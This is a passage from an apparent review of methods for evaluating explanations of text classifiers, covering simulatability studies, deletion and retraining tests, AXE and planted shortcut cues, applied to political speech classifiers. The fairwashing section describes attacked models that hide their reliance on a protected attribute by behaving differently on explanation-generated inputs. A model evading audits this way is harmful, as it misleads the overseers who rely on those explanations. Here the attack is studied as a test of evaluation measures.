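They also ran a counterfactual version, in which participants saw a text, the model's output and later an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of that text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same approach for explanations from language models.

Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and tabular data on personal incomes. Their average accuracy on film reviews was 62.7% before they saw explanations. The results table combines the forward and counterfactual tests.

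| Explanation of film reviews | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | Mean rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor (words that nearly guarantee the output) | +1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.86 |
| Prototype (a similar training example) | +3.7 | ±9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | ±13.3 | 3.85 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | ±11.1 | 4.47 |

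No method clearly helped with text, although LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data. One review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. Changing three words made the classification negative. LIME had listed those words but gave them tiny weights, so participants had no reason to expect the change.

Participants also rated each explanation by how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". If these ratings measured usefulness, people should have predicted more accurately after explanations they rated highly. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This doesn't rule out a link, but researchers would be unwise to substitute ratings for the prediction test.

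Some participants struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they were tested, so Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave 173 crowd workers a test example after every two training examples. The models separated real from fake hotel reviews, a task on which people are only about 60% accurate and have few firm expectations. In both training and testing, participants could also rewrite a review and watch the model's confidence change, but they saw the explanation only in training.

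Explanations still did not clearly improve people's predictions of a model's output. For a fine-tuned BERT, accuracy was 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. For a logistic regression, whose word weights are a faithful explanation by construction, accuracy was 53.1% without the weights and 54.5% with them. A faithful explanation can fail a forward prediction test because people also have to remember the weights and add them up. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

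The editing task separated the methods better. Participants had to lower the model's confidence in its original label without changing what the review said about the stay. In testing, people who had trained without explanations got BERT to change its label on 12.4% of reviews. Those who had trained with LIME did so on 7.7%, and those who had trained with integrated gradients on 13.6%, neither clearly different from the result without explanations. People who had seen highlights in each review and the 20 words most associated with each class did so on 31.6%. The highlights and words came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT.

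These word lists are class explanations, which summarise what the model relies on for a whole category. They may be more useful than highlights because people can apply them to a new text. The same test would suit party classifiers. Participants could try to edit a speech so that the classifier assigns it to another party, without changing the speaker's position. They would succeed more often after learning that the model relies on "also".

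### Newer studies

Recent studies have found gains, but most are small or hard to interpret. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had people infer a model's outputs for beer reviews and news topics. Without explanations, they were already right 80.8% of the time for beer reviews and 70.8% for news topics. The paper's method, which explains outputs through broader concepts instead of single words, raised accuracy significantly. But if participants saw explanations of the same texts they were tested on, the explanations may have revealed the outputs without helping participants understand how the model works.

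*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applies the counterfactual version to self-explanations. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a general-knowledge question and GPT-4's yes-or-no answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is about 14 of the 700 answers in each phase, and its margin of error would be roughly ±5 points if the answers were independent.

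Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that people could apply to the next question, but sometimes they misled people. One participant had predicted GPT-4's answer correctly before reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant then took the comparison as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Researchers who evaluate explanations of political labels should therefore measure how accurately people predict the model's output, and not just ask whether they feel they understand the model.

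Language models can take the participants' place at much lower cost, but they may be even more able to do the task without the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using texts that included film reviews, biographies and news. They balanced correct and incorrect outputs so that always giving the true label would score 50% on average. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70%, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations changed its predictions little. For a classifier of professions, two explanation methods scored exactly the same on the group that included dentists, although one described "dentist" as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other, poorly, as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor".

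Replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues added a sham explanation that only named the predicted class, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a sham explanation in every test. In a party classifier, an explanation that reads "Social Democrats" for Class 1 would also win, without showing how the classifier recognises that party's speeches. Explanations made the clearest difference for emotions that are easily confused, such as anger and annoyance. They may also help with party labels, since single speeches are often hard to classify.

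Using language models in place of people would also change the result. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the two language models' accuracy by about 30 and 15 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions people answered, a language model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

### How many judgements a study needs

Many studies are too small to find a modest improvement. Suppose that people predict a party classifier's output correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 65% with one. The number of independent judgements needed in each condition is approximately

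n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.65. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. This gives 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 judgements per condition.

Judgements are rarely independent, because one person makes many of them. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 judgements each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so the study needs about 3,600 judgements from 120 people in each condition. Judgements of the same text are also correlated, since some speeches are easy for everyone. Showing the same speeches in both conditions partly removes this problem from the comparison, but a study with 20 speeches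 still provides little evidence about speeches in general.

Hase and Bansal collected between 181 and 320 responses per method for text. Their interval for LIME runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so LIME could have helped or harmed people considerably. Arora and colleagues had about 25 people per group judge 30 examples each, which gave about 750 judgements per group. Even if these were all independent, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 57% to 62%. These early experiments make large benefits for text unlikely, but they can't rule out gains of a few points.

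### Explanations of news labels

Two studies examined assisted decisions by having people judge political news with a model's help. In the earlier study, *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019), Horne, Nevo and colleagues recruited 654 crowd workers, who each read three to five articles and rated each article's reliability and bias on ten-point scales. One group saw only the article, another also saw a classifier's score, and a third saw the score with an explanation based on features such as how subjective the text was.

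Seeing the classifier's score with the explanation made people's ratings more accurate. Frequent news readers and people familiar with politics were much better at recognising bias and unreliability than people who often read and shared news on social media. The results can't show whether the explanation helped people think for themselves or made them more willing to follow the classifier. Five raters, including four of the study's authors, supplied the correct labels, and the study used only articles on which all five agreed. The classifier was right about all of these articles, so anyone who moved towards its score became more accurate. A study also needs articles that the classifier gets wrong to distinguish between the two possibilities.

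Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to label US news articles as left, centre or right and to state their confidence. Participants then saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation, and could change their answer. Their confidence rose significantly whether or not GPT-4's label matched the label of the article's publisher.

People had about three times the odds of changing their label after a detailed explanation as after a brief one. If 10% of people switched after a brief explanation, for example, tripled odds would mean 25% switched after a detailed one. This is good evidence that the wording influences people, but weaker evidence that it misleads them. A left-leaning outlet can publish a neutral article, so a reader who moves away from the publisher's label may have judged the article correctly. The rise in confidence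 may also have come partly from GPT-4's label, or from a second look at the article.

### Persuasion by the explanation

An explanation can make a label seem right because it is persuasive. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with 100 common-sense questions. For each question, they had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against the correct answer, and did the same for a wrong answer. After reading one or both arguments about an answer, people rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people had seen no argument.

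| Answer and question set | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, social situations | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Wrong, social situations | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Correct, general common sense | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Wrong, general common sense | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

People rated wrong answers almost half a point more plausible when they read an argument in favour, but they rated correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers may take an argument for something obvious as a hint that it is less certain. Another possible reason is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, perhaps with somewhat different raters. Comparing arguments for and against avoids that problem. Ratings of the same wrong answers differed by 0.96 and 0.90 points depending on which argument people read.

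None of the questions were political, and the size of the effect may not carry over to political text. But the arguments swayed people even on common-sense questions, where they have everyday experience to draw on. They may have less relevant experience when they judge whether an unfamiliar manifesto paragraph is populist, so a fluent explanation could lead them to rate both the explanation and a wrong label highly.

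A researcher can adapt Palta and colleagues' design as a control by showing one group an explanation of the classifier's label and another group an equally fluent argument for a different label. If the first group finds "right-wing" as convincing as the second group finds "left-wing", their ratings measure the quality of the argument. When the explanation consists of highlighted words, randomly chosen words can serve as the control, as they did in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiments.

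### The judges' own politics

Wang and colleagues attribute disagreement over media bias partly to readers' ideological priors. Politics could affect how people rate an explanation as well as which words they mark, and the mean rating can then depend on who is in the sample. Suppose opposition supporters give Method 1's explanation 6 out of 7 on average and government supporters give it 3. A sample with 70% opposition supporters will produce a mean of 5.1, and one with 30% will produce 3.9. This 1.2-point difference is larger than the 0.93 points between the best-rated and worst-rated methods for text in Hase and Bansal's study.

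Forward prediction is less exposed to this problem because people's predictions are scored against the model's output, which doesn't depend on their views. Their political assumptions can still affect how well they predict. Someone who assumes that only the left defends the unemployed will predict "left" for many speeches, and will look accurate if the classifier has learned the same association. An explanation may then do little to improve this person's predictions but help someone with different assumptions.

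Researchers can limit these effects by recording party allegiance before the task and assigning explanations at random within each political camp. Reporting results for each camp separately requires a larger study. Under the earlier assumptions, each camp needs about 1,470 independent judgements per condition to detect a gain of five points. Showing that an explanation helps one camp five points more than the other requires about twice as many judgements per condition in each camp.

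## Does deleting the highlighted words show whether the model used them?

A deletion test needs no annotators or readers, so their politics cannot affect the result. The researcher removes the highlighted words from a text, or removes everything else, then runs the classifier again and measures how much its output changes. If the classifier relied on the highlighted words, its confidence in the label should fall when they are removed and hold steady when only they are kept.

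### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measured this with two scores that Carton and colleagues also applied, in a slightly different form, to human rationales:

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|highlighted words only)

Here x is the text and p(y|x) is the probability of the label y that the model predicts for it. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Carton and colleagues subtract a similar difference from 1, so in their version higher sufficiency is better.)

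Suppose a fine-tuned BERT assigns Party A a probability of 0.90 for the invented sentence "Madam Speaker, this government has also cut support for the unemployed."

| Highlighted words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1: unemployed, cut, support, government | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Method 2: also, unemployed, Speaker, cut | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

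Method 2 does better on both tests, although most readers would find its list less convincing. Both lists contain "unemployed" and "cut", so the difference comes from "also" and "Speaker" in one list and "support" and "government" in the other.

We can check the tests on the two simple models introduced earlier, because we know their weights. The first model relies on the words that Method 1 highlights, and the second relies on those that Method 2 highlights.

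| | First model: comprehensiveness | First model: sufficiency | Second model: comprehensiveness | Second model: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Method 2 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

For each model, the list that matches its weights scores best on both tests. Measuring agreement with a rationale could not guarantee that result. But no set of fixed weights could produce all four probabilities in the BERT example, so the result there can't be checked against a list of weights.

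A list's score also needs to be compared with the scores of other lists. The sentence has only 330 possible lists of four words, so a researcher could score them all. If fifty other lists had a comprehensiveness above 0.55, Method 2's advantage over Method 1 would be much less impressive. For longer texts, the researcher can score a random sample of lists instead.

### Averaging over several cut-offs

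The choice of four words was arbitrary. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the changes, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They do the same for sufficiency. In an eleven-word sentence, several of these cut-offs give the same number of words, so deleting one, two, three and then four words is simpler. Averaged this way, comprehensiveness for the second simple model is 0.27 for Method 2 and 0.10 for Method 1.

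The benchmark contains seven datasets, none of them political. The table gives AOPC scores for two of them. "Attention" ranks words by the weights the network uses to combine information from different words, and "random" ranks them by chance.

| | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Fact-checking: comprehensiveness | Fact-checking: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
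| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On fact-checking, randomly chosen words did just as well as those chosen by attention, whose sufficiency of 0.122 might look respectable without that random baseline. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness in six of the seven datasets. Attention agreed best with human rationales in five, so the method that best matches annotators may not be the best at finding the words that most affect the model.

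Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, count changes of label instead of changes in probability. In the two-party example, deleting Method 1's words leaves Party A ahead at 0.60, while deleting Method 2's words flips the label. Keeping only the words from either list preserves the original label, so the sufficiency test no longer distinguishes the methods. In a nine-party classifier, a tiny change in probability can flip the label if the top two parties were nearly level, so the number of flips depends partly on how close the original predictions were.

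### Cut texts are unlike the training data

Keeping only Method 2's words leaves "Speaker also cut unemployed", and keeping only Method 1's leaves "government cut support unemployed". These fragments are out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), so the classifier's output may change because the text is unusual rather than because particular words are missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier labeled 76.68% of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the first classifier failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unfamiliar.

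The effect also occurs in text, though the measured differences are smaller. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways and compared the resulting accuracy. They cut the words out, replaced them with a marker for a hidden word, replaced their numerical representations with zeros, stopped the network from attending to them, or averaged the model's predictions over words that another language model considered likely in the gaps. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, using zeros gave an accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the marker. Filling the gaps with likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural sentences. One possible reason is that a likely word can itself be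 evidence for the wrong label, as when a word filled into a speech suggests another party.

The same explanation can therefore get different scores depending on how the researcher removes the words. Hase and colleagues recommend using the marker or blocking attention when the model was not trained on incomplete texts.

They also reject the usual form of the objection, which is that nobody can tell whether lost information or unfamiliar input caused a drop. For a particular trained model, they argue, the cause is clear, because someone replaced the words and the output changed. They are concerned instead with what determined the new output. They imagine a BERT that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If a researcher replaces the only word with a marker, the model still has to give an output, but nothing in training taught it what that output should be. The output then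 depends largely on things like the random numbers used to start training. Two party classifiers could likewise agree on every complete speech but disagree about a fragment like "Speaker also cut unemployed", so their deletion scores would differ even if they had learned the same things about the parties.

Under this argument, deletion tests can still help researchers find out how an existing model behaves. But a researcher who wants to say what a classifier learned from parliamentary speeches should repeat the test on several copies trained from different random starts.

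### Redundant words hide each other

A long speech may contain many separate clues to the speaker's party. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 for Party A if a speech contains "unemployed" or "benefits", and 0.50 if it contains neither. If both words occur, deleting only one doesn't change the output. An explanation that names only "unemployed" then has a comprehensiveness of 0, although the model responds to that word. Its sufficiency is also 0, a perfect score, but an explanation that names only "benefits" gets the same score. Comprehensiveness wrongly makes both words look irrelevant, and a perfect sufficiency score doesn't mean the explanation names every word the model uses.

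Probabilities near 1 make the problem worse. Suppose the evidence in a short sentence adds up to 2.2 before the logistic function turns it into a probability of 0.90. Deleting words worth 2 points lowers the probability to 0.55. In a long speech whose evidence adds up to 6, deleting words worth the same 2 points lowers it only from 0.998 to 0.982. The words contribute equally in both texts, but the drop is more than twenty times smaller in the speech. Measuring changes before the logistic step removes this distortion, although it doesn't help with the model that needs only one of two words.

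The effect of a deletion can be even harder to see when a classifier's outputs are combined for each member. Sulollari and colleagues got their best results by averaging the outputs over all of a member's speeches. If a member gave 50 speeches, even changing the output for one of them from 1 to 0 would lower the average by only 0.02. A deletion test for such a classifier would have to remove the words from every speech at once.

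Researchers can look for redundant clues by deleting more words at once. But the more words they delete, the less the remaining text resembles a speech.

### Scores from different models

A researcher might want to know whether explanations are more faithful for a classifier of speeches or a classifier of manifestos. Raw deletion scores cannot answer this, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC*. They use a version of AOPC that deletes one word at a time until none remain:

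AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words)]

Here N is the number of words, f is the model's output, and i runs from 1 to N. Comprehensiveness is measured by deleting the highest-ranked words first, and sufficiency by deleting the lowest-ranked words first.

One of their examples has two linear models with four inputs each. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all inputs equal 1, both models output 1, and each weight is the true contribution of its input. But a correct explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second concentrates more of its weight on one input. The score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. The highest possible score is 0.6 for a model that needs only one input from each pair, and 0.925 for a model with the same weights that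 needs both.

The remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for a given model and text, and then rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

After this correction, the correct explanations of the two linear models both score 1 for comprehensiveness. The correction can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. Edin and colleagues found that, among neural classifiers applied to short customer reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. If a speech classifier and a manifesto classifier had these maximum scores and a minimum of 0, raw scores of 0.25 and 0.40 would become 0.83 and 0.50.

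Normalisation matters much less when comparing explanation methods on a single model. Edin and colleagues compared eight methods on five datasets of longer texts, covering reviews, news topics and relations between sentences. The rankings of methods before and after normalisation correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order), while the rankings of models correlated at 0.25 to 1. A researcher choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one party classifier can therefore probably use raw scores.

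N words can be ordered in N! ways, too many to try for longer texts, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the most promising B orderings at each step. This needs about BN² runs of the model. With B = 5, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The dataset of news topics needed B = 1,000 for stable results. If the time grew in proportion to B, a 512-token text would then take about 33 hours, and many parliamentary speeches are longer than that. The method also relies on incomplete texts and does not make them any more like the texts the model was trained on.

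### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar inputs with ROAR (remove and retrain). They use an explanation method to rank the inputs in every training and test example, replace the highest-ranked share with an uninformative value, and train a new model from scratch on the modified data. If the method found important inputs, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after random removal. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share removed.

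They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, so they knew in advance that only four carried information about the label. They then ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order, with the twelve useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless inputs, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all twelve and started removing the informative ones. On photographs, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal.

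However, the retrained model is not the one that the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a drop in accuracy makes it very likely that the original model used the removed inputs. This inference is weaker for party classification. Suppose that a classifier relies on "also" and an explanation correctly ranks that word first. A new classifier that never sees "also" may learn to use "Speaker" instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure. Conversely, if an explanation wrongly lists policy words that the original classifier ignored, deleting them could still lower the new classifier's accuracy. ROAR mostly measures whether the removed words carry information about the parties that other words cannot replace. That may interest a political scientist, but it does not show whether the original classifier used those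 words.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted the method to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). Their Recursive ROAR masks some of the top-ranked words, retrains the model, ranks the remaining words again and repeats. If "unemployed" and "benefits" carry the same information, "benefits" can rise in the ranking once "unemployed" is masked. They tested four explanation methods on eight datasets with two kinds of neural network, and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. An explanation method's success on film reviews is therefore weak support for using it on speeches. Recursion also moves the test further from the original model, because each new ranking describes a newly trained model.

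*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that retraining can also favour explanations that contain less information about the model. Blurring an explanation often improves its ROAR score, even though blurring doesn't use the model. Text has no exact equivalent of blur, but spreading each word's importance score over its neighbours comes close and could be worth testing as a control.

Another option is to train the original model on incomplete texts too, so that the researcher can test the same model that makes the predictions. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. It raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

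Deletion scores often became much worse after this training. When Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the best, comprehensiveness on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. They take such falls as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores. That is plausible, but the comparison is between two different models. The extra training could have changed how many words the model relies on, and therefore the highest possible score. Edin and colleagues list the study among eleven whose conclusions may be wrong because they compare different models.

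*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines this kind of training with the recursive test. The researcher trains the model once on partly masked texts, then masks perhaps 10% of the words at a time, re-ranking the rest after each step. A separate check at each step tests whether the masked text still resembles the training data. The explanation passes only if accuracy falls further than it does with random masking. For a new party classifier, this seems a better choice than ROAR, since it tests the actual model and needs only one round of training. Auditors who cannot retrain a finished classifier can't use this method.

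### Comparing translations instead of cutting texts

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) translate the text instead of deleting words. They give a multilingual model a sentence in English and the same sentence in another language, and compute an explanation for each that scores its words. Software matches the words across languages, so that the scores for German "20" and "Uhr" together correspond to the score for English "8pm". They measure faithfulness by the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Across translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, the correlation averaged 0.72 for the best gradient method and 0.04 for LIME.

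Both versions are ordinary sentences with no words deleted. The test suits multilingual parliaments, where official translations exist. But it assumes that a model relies on equivalent words in both versions. A party classifier might rely on "också" in Swedish speeches but not on "also" in English ones, and faithful explanations would then differ. A method that simply gave nouns high scores would produce similar explanations in both languages, whatever the model did.

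### AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE (ground-truth agnostic explanation evaluation), which neither alters inputs nor needs a correct explanation. They start from three principles. Local contextualisation means that a measure shouldn't always prefer the same explanation when the data point changes. Model relativism means that it shouldn't always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. On-manifold evaluation means that an explanation's score shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. (The manifold is the region in which real data lie.)

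They use the first two principles to argue against ground-truth measures. An answer key is the same for every model if annotators mark the correct features for each data point, and the same for every data point if researchers take it from a linear model's weights. Common measures also compare only the order or sign of the feature weights, so weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same result as weights of 0.02 and 0.01.

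The objection to annotators is as strong for speeches as for tables of data, but the objection to weights is weaker. In a linear text classifier that counts words, each word contributes its weight multiplied by its count, and an absent word contributes nothing, so the correct explanation changes from speech to speech. Comparing only how the words rank by contribution loses the size of those contributions, but it still distinguishes the two simple models, because their lists differ.

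Rawal and colleagues argue that deletion tests and similar tests, which they call sensitivity measures, share the assumptions of the methods being tested. A test that alters inputs in much the same way as LIME tends to favour LIME, and other ways of altering inputs correspond to gradients or SHAP. DeYoung and colleagues' good results for LIME are therefore less independent than they seem. Hase and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem for text. Random search for high-scoring sets of words beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons with the same computing budget, because it optimised the test score directly.

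AXE instead measures whether the highlighted features help to predict the model's output on real data. It works as follows:

1. For a data point, take the n features to which the explanation gives the largest scores, ignoring their sign.
2. Compare that point with the other data points using only these n features, and find its k nearest neighbours.
3. Predict the model's output for the point from its outputs for the neighbours.
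4. Repeat this for every data point and explanation, and report how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

The algorithm printed in Rawal and colleagues' paper doesn't exclude the data point from its own neighbours. Anyone who implements it has to add this exclusion, because otherwise almost any explanation would look perfect with k = 1. Researchers can also repeat the procedure for every value of n and use the area under the resulting curve, which takes the whole ranking into account.

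A small example shows how AXE differs from a sensitivity test. A model outputs 1 whenever its first input is above zero and ignores the second. The data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The points closest to (2, 2) on the first input almost all have an output of 1, so an explanation that names this input scores about 1. The points closest on the second input have a mixture of outputs, so the wrong explanation, which names that input, scores about 0.5. A sensitivity test that shifts the first input slightly finds no change, because the output stays at 1 until that input reaches zero. Shifts large enough to change the output are more likely to produce unrealistic data.

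AXE scores for a single data point can be coarse. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, with n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These scores look like fractions of five neighbours. If so, SHAP and integrated gradients differ by only one neighbour. Averages over many data points are more trustworthy.

### The fairwashing test

Fairwashing means producing explanations that hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Rawal and colleagues replicated a known attack on LIME and SHAP. The attacked models base their predictions for real people only on the protected attribute, but behave differently on the artificial data that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanations show a harmless "foil" feature instead. A vendor could similarly build a media bias classifier that classifies articles by the outlet's name but switches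 to loaded adjectives when it detects missing words. A deletion test could then also point to the adjectives.

The experiment used three datasets, on credit, reoffending and crime, and ten attacked models. Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with PGI, the average change in output after altering the most important features, and PGU, the same average for the least important ones. For each model, they constructed explanations that named the protected attribute, a foil or another feature as the most important. A measure passed if it scored the explanation naming the protected attribute above every explanation naming a foil.

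AXE passed all ten tests, while PGI failed three and PGU failed seven. AXE scored the protected attribute between 0.955 and 1.000, and the foils between 0.680 and 0.765. Some of PGI's passes were also doubtful. For one model that predicted reoffending, PGI scored the protected attribute at 0.006 and the foil at 0, but scored unrelated features at 0.067.

This setting favoured AXE because each model used one attribute for real people, so that attribute alone should predict almost every output. A party classifier may rely on hundreds of words, none of which predicts much alone. The foils scored around 0.7, which shows that an irrelevant feature can score well above zero, perhaps because many outputs were the same. A score of 0.7 for a political text classifier would therefore need to be compared with the score for randomly chosen words.

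### AXE and political text

Rawal and colleagues restricted AXE to tabular data, in which every row has the same columns. To apply it to speeches, a researcher would first have to choose features that every speech has. The simplest feature is whether a given word occurs. Method 1's four words allow only sixteen combinations, and every speech that contains all four is equally close to the original. The researcher could use all of these speeches instead of choosing k of them arbitrarily.

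Suppose that 200 other speeches contain Method 1's four words and the classifier assigns 150 of them to Party A. Another 300 contain Method 2's four words, and it assigns 270 of these to Party A. A majority vote predicts Party A from either list, so the accuracy used by AXE would not separate the methods on this text. The share of neighbours assigned to Party A would separate them, since it is 0.75 for Method 1 and 0.90 for Method 2. Almost every long speech contains "also", so for very common words the researcher would need to count how often the word occurs relative to the speech's length. Rare names leave too few neighbours. Using a neural network's numerical representation of each word would avoid the ties, but in a model like BERT the representation of "cut" also carries information about the surrounding sentence, so the word could get credit for its context.

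Sun and colleagues tested a related idea on text. They trained a second neural network, called an agent, to predict the first model's output, once with explanations added to the text and once without. The gain in accuracy measures how useful the explanations are. On data from fact-checking and from relations between sentences, explanations that scored pairs of phrases helped the agent most. However, the agent also receives the explanation of each new text, and this explanation could give away the label, as it could when people do forward prediction. For example, if a method tends to highlight "unemployed" when the model predicts the left, the agent can learn to read the label from the highlight, although Sun and colleagues argue that highlighted words add no information beyond the text.

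AXE has a more basic limitation for political text. If "unemployed" and "benefits" usually occur in the same speeches, a classifier may rely only on "unemployed", yet an explanation that names "benefits" will predict its outputs almost as well. Deleting "benefits" would expose the mistake, because the classifier's output would stay the same unless the gap in the sentence affected it.

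## What can be learned by planting a cue whose role is known?

When "unemployed" and "benefits" usually occur in the same speeches, it is hard to tell which one a classifier relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue, a word or pattern they tie to a label, and training a model on the altered texts. If the model's output then follows the cue, they know one thing the model relies on and can check whether an explanation method finds it. This gives them ground truth about the model, but not about the parties or what readers would accept as a reason.

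### The protocol

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out six steps for testing explanations of text classifiers:

1. Choose the kind of cue that an explanation method ought to find.
2. Copy some texts at random from a real dataset, insert the cue, and give each copy the label that the cue dictates, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the original data, and make a separate test set in which every text contains a cue.
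3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same type on the mixed data. Both should do about equally well on unaltered texts.
4. Confirm that the second model relies on the cue. It should label nearly all the texts in the altered test set correctly, while the first model should do no better than chance.
5. Use each explanation method to rank the words in the altered texts by their importance to the second model.
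6. Measure how often the cue comes out on top.

The inserted tokens don't occur in the original data, so they have no prior association with either label. Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens always occur together and their order determines the label. For the two-token cues, they also inserted one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that the presence of one inserted token did not indicate the label.

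Classifiers pick up similar cues without anyone planting them. If a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the text. A party classifier could do the same with a manifesto paragraph that names its own party.

The main score is precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the cue. The researchers looked at the top word for a one-token cue and the top two words for a two-token cue. They also measured how many of the top-ranked words it takes, on average, to include the whole cue.

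### A planted token in party speeches

Suppose a researcher has speeches from two parties. She copies some at random and inserts the meaningless token "qav" or "qbv" into each copy. She labels every copy with "qav" as Party A and every copy with "qbv" as Party B, regardless of who gave the speech. She trains a classifier on the originals and copies, then takes 200 new speeches that contain "qav" and that the classifier assigns to Party A. Swapping "qav" for "qbv" flips the prediction in 196 of them (98%).

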